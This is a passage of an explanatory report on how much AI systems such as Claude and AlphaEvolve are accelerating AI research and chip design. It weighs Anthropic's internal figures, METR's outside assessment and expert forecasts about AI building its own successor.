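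| | C compiler | TypeScript compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100,000 lines | 1.3 million lines |
| Cost of AI use | About $20,000 | About $24,000 |
| Time | About two weeks | Two weeks |
| Tests passed | About 99% in most test suites | All 181,711 |
| Speed | Its output runs more slowly than that of GCC, the standard free compiler, with optimisation off | Runs 1.61 times as fast as Microsoft's version |
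| What the AI could work from | A published language standard, existing tests and GCC for comparison | Microsoft's complete program and its tests |

IBM's first FORTRAN compiler took 18 person-years, but its developers also had to design the language and work out how to produce efficient code. Claude had much less to decide. For C, people had defined the language long before, and Claude's training data almost certainly included earlier compilers. For TypeScript, it had a complete program to translate. In Brooks's terms, people had already done most of the essential work, and AI did the accidental work very cheaply.

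The C project also ran into the limit on parallel work that Trammell describes. When the agents tried to compile Linux, a large operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler, so that different agents found different bugs. This worked only because a finished compiler already existed. The new compiler still relied on GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs.

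Browne's project shows how much both the model and the approach can matter. An earlier attempt with OpenAI's Codex cost more than $420,000 over several months and reached only about 84 per cent compatibility. Claude discarded that code, started again and had a first version in ten hours. Browne has never read the finished program, so confidence in it rests almost entirely on the tests, which cover a great deal but may miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

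Neither compiler has clearly improved Claude. The C compiler produces slower programs than the existing free one, so there is little reason to use it for AI work. The TypeScript compiler could help, because AI agents that write TypeScript can use it to check their changes. If an agent spends a tenth of its time waiting for those checks, a compiler 1.61 times as fast would reduce its total time by about 4 per cent.

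### How long one round takes

AlphaEvolve is the clearest case of an AI system that improved the process that makes it, though only by about 1 per cent. Better chips could bring larger gains, but much more slowly. Google sent its Trillium chip for manufacture in October 2022 and announced it 19 months later, in May 2024. If designing a chip takes 18 months and the remaining steps take 19, halving the design time would shorten the full cycle from 37 months to 28. If the design took only a week, as Ricursive hopes, the cycle would still take more than 19 months, slightly over half the original time.

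Google announces a new TPU about once a year because it works on several generations at once. Ironwood followed Trillium in April 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *Two new TPUs to power the next wave of AI training* (2026) reports the launch of the eighth generation in April 2026. If those chips also took 19 months from finished design to announcement, Google had finished designing Ironwood before it announced Trillium, and Trillium could have helped with only the last few months of the eighth generation's design. A better TPU therefore mainly helps design chips that come out two or more generations later.

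AlphaEvolve can find a faster kernel in days, but AlphaEvolve itself improves only after Google uses the kernel to train a new Gemini. Training a leading model takes about three months, and the faster kernel shortens that by less than a day.

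## How far AI has sped up AI companies' own research

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel was one small improvement that outsiders could trace. AI companies' own records cover thousands of such uses of AI and might show their combined effect, but they measure four different things, and each can rise without the next one rising.

AI can write more of a company's code without engineers producing more, for instance if they spend the time saved checking it. Engineers can also produce more code without getting more research done, because some of it may be wordy or unnecessary. Even if AI completes more research tasks, progress may not speed up if the company is short of compute or of people to decide what to try next. Progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as a new training method.

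Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In the table, "merged code" means code the company has accepted into its shared programs. The last row is an outside estimate.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Merged code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) |
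| Staff estimates of their output, compared with working without AI | 4 times (March 2026) | About 12 times (October 2026) |
| Research work led by Claude | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Pace of progress on well-specified tasks | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | About 2 times (October 2026) |

### From lines of code to research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the 80 per cent figure as conservative because the company's records miss some of Claude's lines and ordinary programs generated some of the rest. A simple calculation supports this. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and 800 in 2026, and Claude wrote 80 per cent of the 800, the remaining 160 lines are still 60 per cent more than the engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who leave most of their coding to AI are unlikely to be writing that much more by hand.

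Anthropic also says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. He was giving his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and other work combine as tools and people do in the growth equation:

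research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

The eightfold rise in merged code means that either code can partly replace other work or a lot of the new code is of little value. If every result needed fixed amounts of code and other work, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, because they could do only twice as much of the other work even if coding took no time.

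Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. His colleagues at METR use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa roughly estimates that ten developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI. Correcting for that leaves 4.4 times as much code and about twice as much research. His central estimate for the gain from coding agents is about 2.5 times.

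Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many people may have answered without much thought. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. By October, users of the company's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Those answers came from informal polls, and programmers in METR's randomised trial had thought AI saved them time when it was slowing them down.

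Some of the extra output is also work that would not have been worth doing without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent that long on the fixes, so the company didn't save four years of work. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports a similar pattern at a group that developed an AI model for research, where 56 participants judged that about a third of the tasks they had completed with AI would have been infeasible without it.

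More code also creates more review work, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. It also reports that its staff have more ideas than the company can pursue. Claude now eases the review bottleneck by checking every proposed change before it is merged. The company found that these checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website.

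### Research tasks that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (no person involved). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the levels that matter most at present. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

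Claude led 1 per cent of the work in March and 26 per cent in August. In August it at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and internal messages. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the company grouped these into a tree of 542 types of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that AI is judging AI's work. If Claude overrated its own role, the figure would be too high, but the same bias in March and August could not by itself explain such a steep rise.

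The 26 per cent figure is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, if that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 35 per cent faster. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with most of the rest, but people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads. The figure is not a tool share either, because a person who takes a day to choose the next experiment can delay a lot of work that AI leads.

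Claude performs much better when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original program was, so real training may not speed up as much.

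Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on records of its researchers' work. The company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, gave Claude only the record up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. The figure for the best model of the previous November was 51 per cent. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 per cent of the time. This makes Claude useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but a company that followed its advice at every step would probably do worse than one that left the decisions to its researchers.

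*Atria Dawn* reports a similar division of work. In its 769 task records, AI agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. It also warns that a model may get better at the tasks it trains on without getting better at developing its successor.

Other companies have published less. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026, but Chan and colleagues describe AI companies' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven. They quote OpenAI as saying it uses AI in practically every part of the company, with agents helping to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. Neither statement includes a figure for how much faster research has become. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks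 that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### METR's estimate of the pace

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

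METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own earlier figure was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released. Weighing all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

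The result depends on METR's method, and other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further reasons METR gives for caution. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

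METR guesses that AI's help accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace would have risen by only 20 per cent without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Other factors have sped up progress before, when AI agents could do little research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the pace of progress across the industry nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared.

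Kwa had reached a similar figure in July using a different method. Research depends on compute as well as labour, so he used AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of progress varies as the speed of labour to the power of 0.55. Under that assumption, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Both calculations depend on Anthropic's data and on rough guesses, so their agreement only modestly supports the figure.

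Nobody knows how much progress as a whole speeds up when labour gets faster. Anthropic once estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, so if it observed a fourfold gain, doubling would take a fortyfold one. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research finds this very hard to believe and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. With a power law like Greenblatt's fitted to each estimate, a true fourfold gain would make progress 30 per cent faster on Anthropic's estimate and 80 per cent faster on Redwood's.

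Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to go faster. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. It does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team had not expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

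Company reports can also understate the speed-up. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said a speed-up above 2 was plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

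On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That threshold applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't confirm that AI has already doubled the pace of progress.

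### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Progress can average twice last year's pace either because the pace doubled at the start of the year and stayed there, or because it climbed steadily from the old pace to three times that. Progress is still accelerating at the end of the year only in the second case. With only a handful of new models, whose scores are uncertain, researchers can hardly tell which case occurred.

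METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that might stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

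Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in July 2026 that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, which was less than the 15 per cent needed for AI progress to accelerate by itself. Compounded over ten points, the estimated rate would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold increase needed.

METR's assessment does not show whether Anthropic has passed this threshold, because it measures how fast the scores rise, not how much each point adds to productivity. Anthropic may be getting closer to the threshold, however. It finished training three new internal models between July and October, too late to be included in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, and Chan and colleagues also think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

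### What experts expect

Some forecasters extend the recent trends. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's index that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's forecast assumes that six months of ratings by Claude show how soon AI will be able to do the hardest tasks after it can do the easier ones. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months.

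Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, has estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He sees internal data that outsiders don't, but his company also benefits if investors believe him. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was doing its assessment. Scientific American reports that sceptics see such warnings as a business strategy, and quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thinks the big AI companies are joining a "hype train".

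A commercial motive does not make a forecast wrong, and it can push a forecast in either direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, whose chip sales a slowdown would affect, disagreed.

Other sceptics object to the argument itself. The computer scientist Peter Bentley has long argued that an AI system can't simply rewrite itself into a superintelligence, because more intelligent systems need more extensive testing. The growing cost of verifying chips and Anthropic's shortage of code reviewers both fit this view. His argument would be much weaker if AI could do the testing reliably.

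In 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but those at universities were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at companies. The sample was small and the interviewers had chosen people they considered leading researchers, so the results can't show how common either view is in the field, or why the two groups differ. Company researchers may expect faster progress because they use unreleased models, or because people who expect it are more likely to take jobs at those companies.
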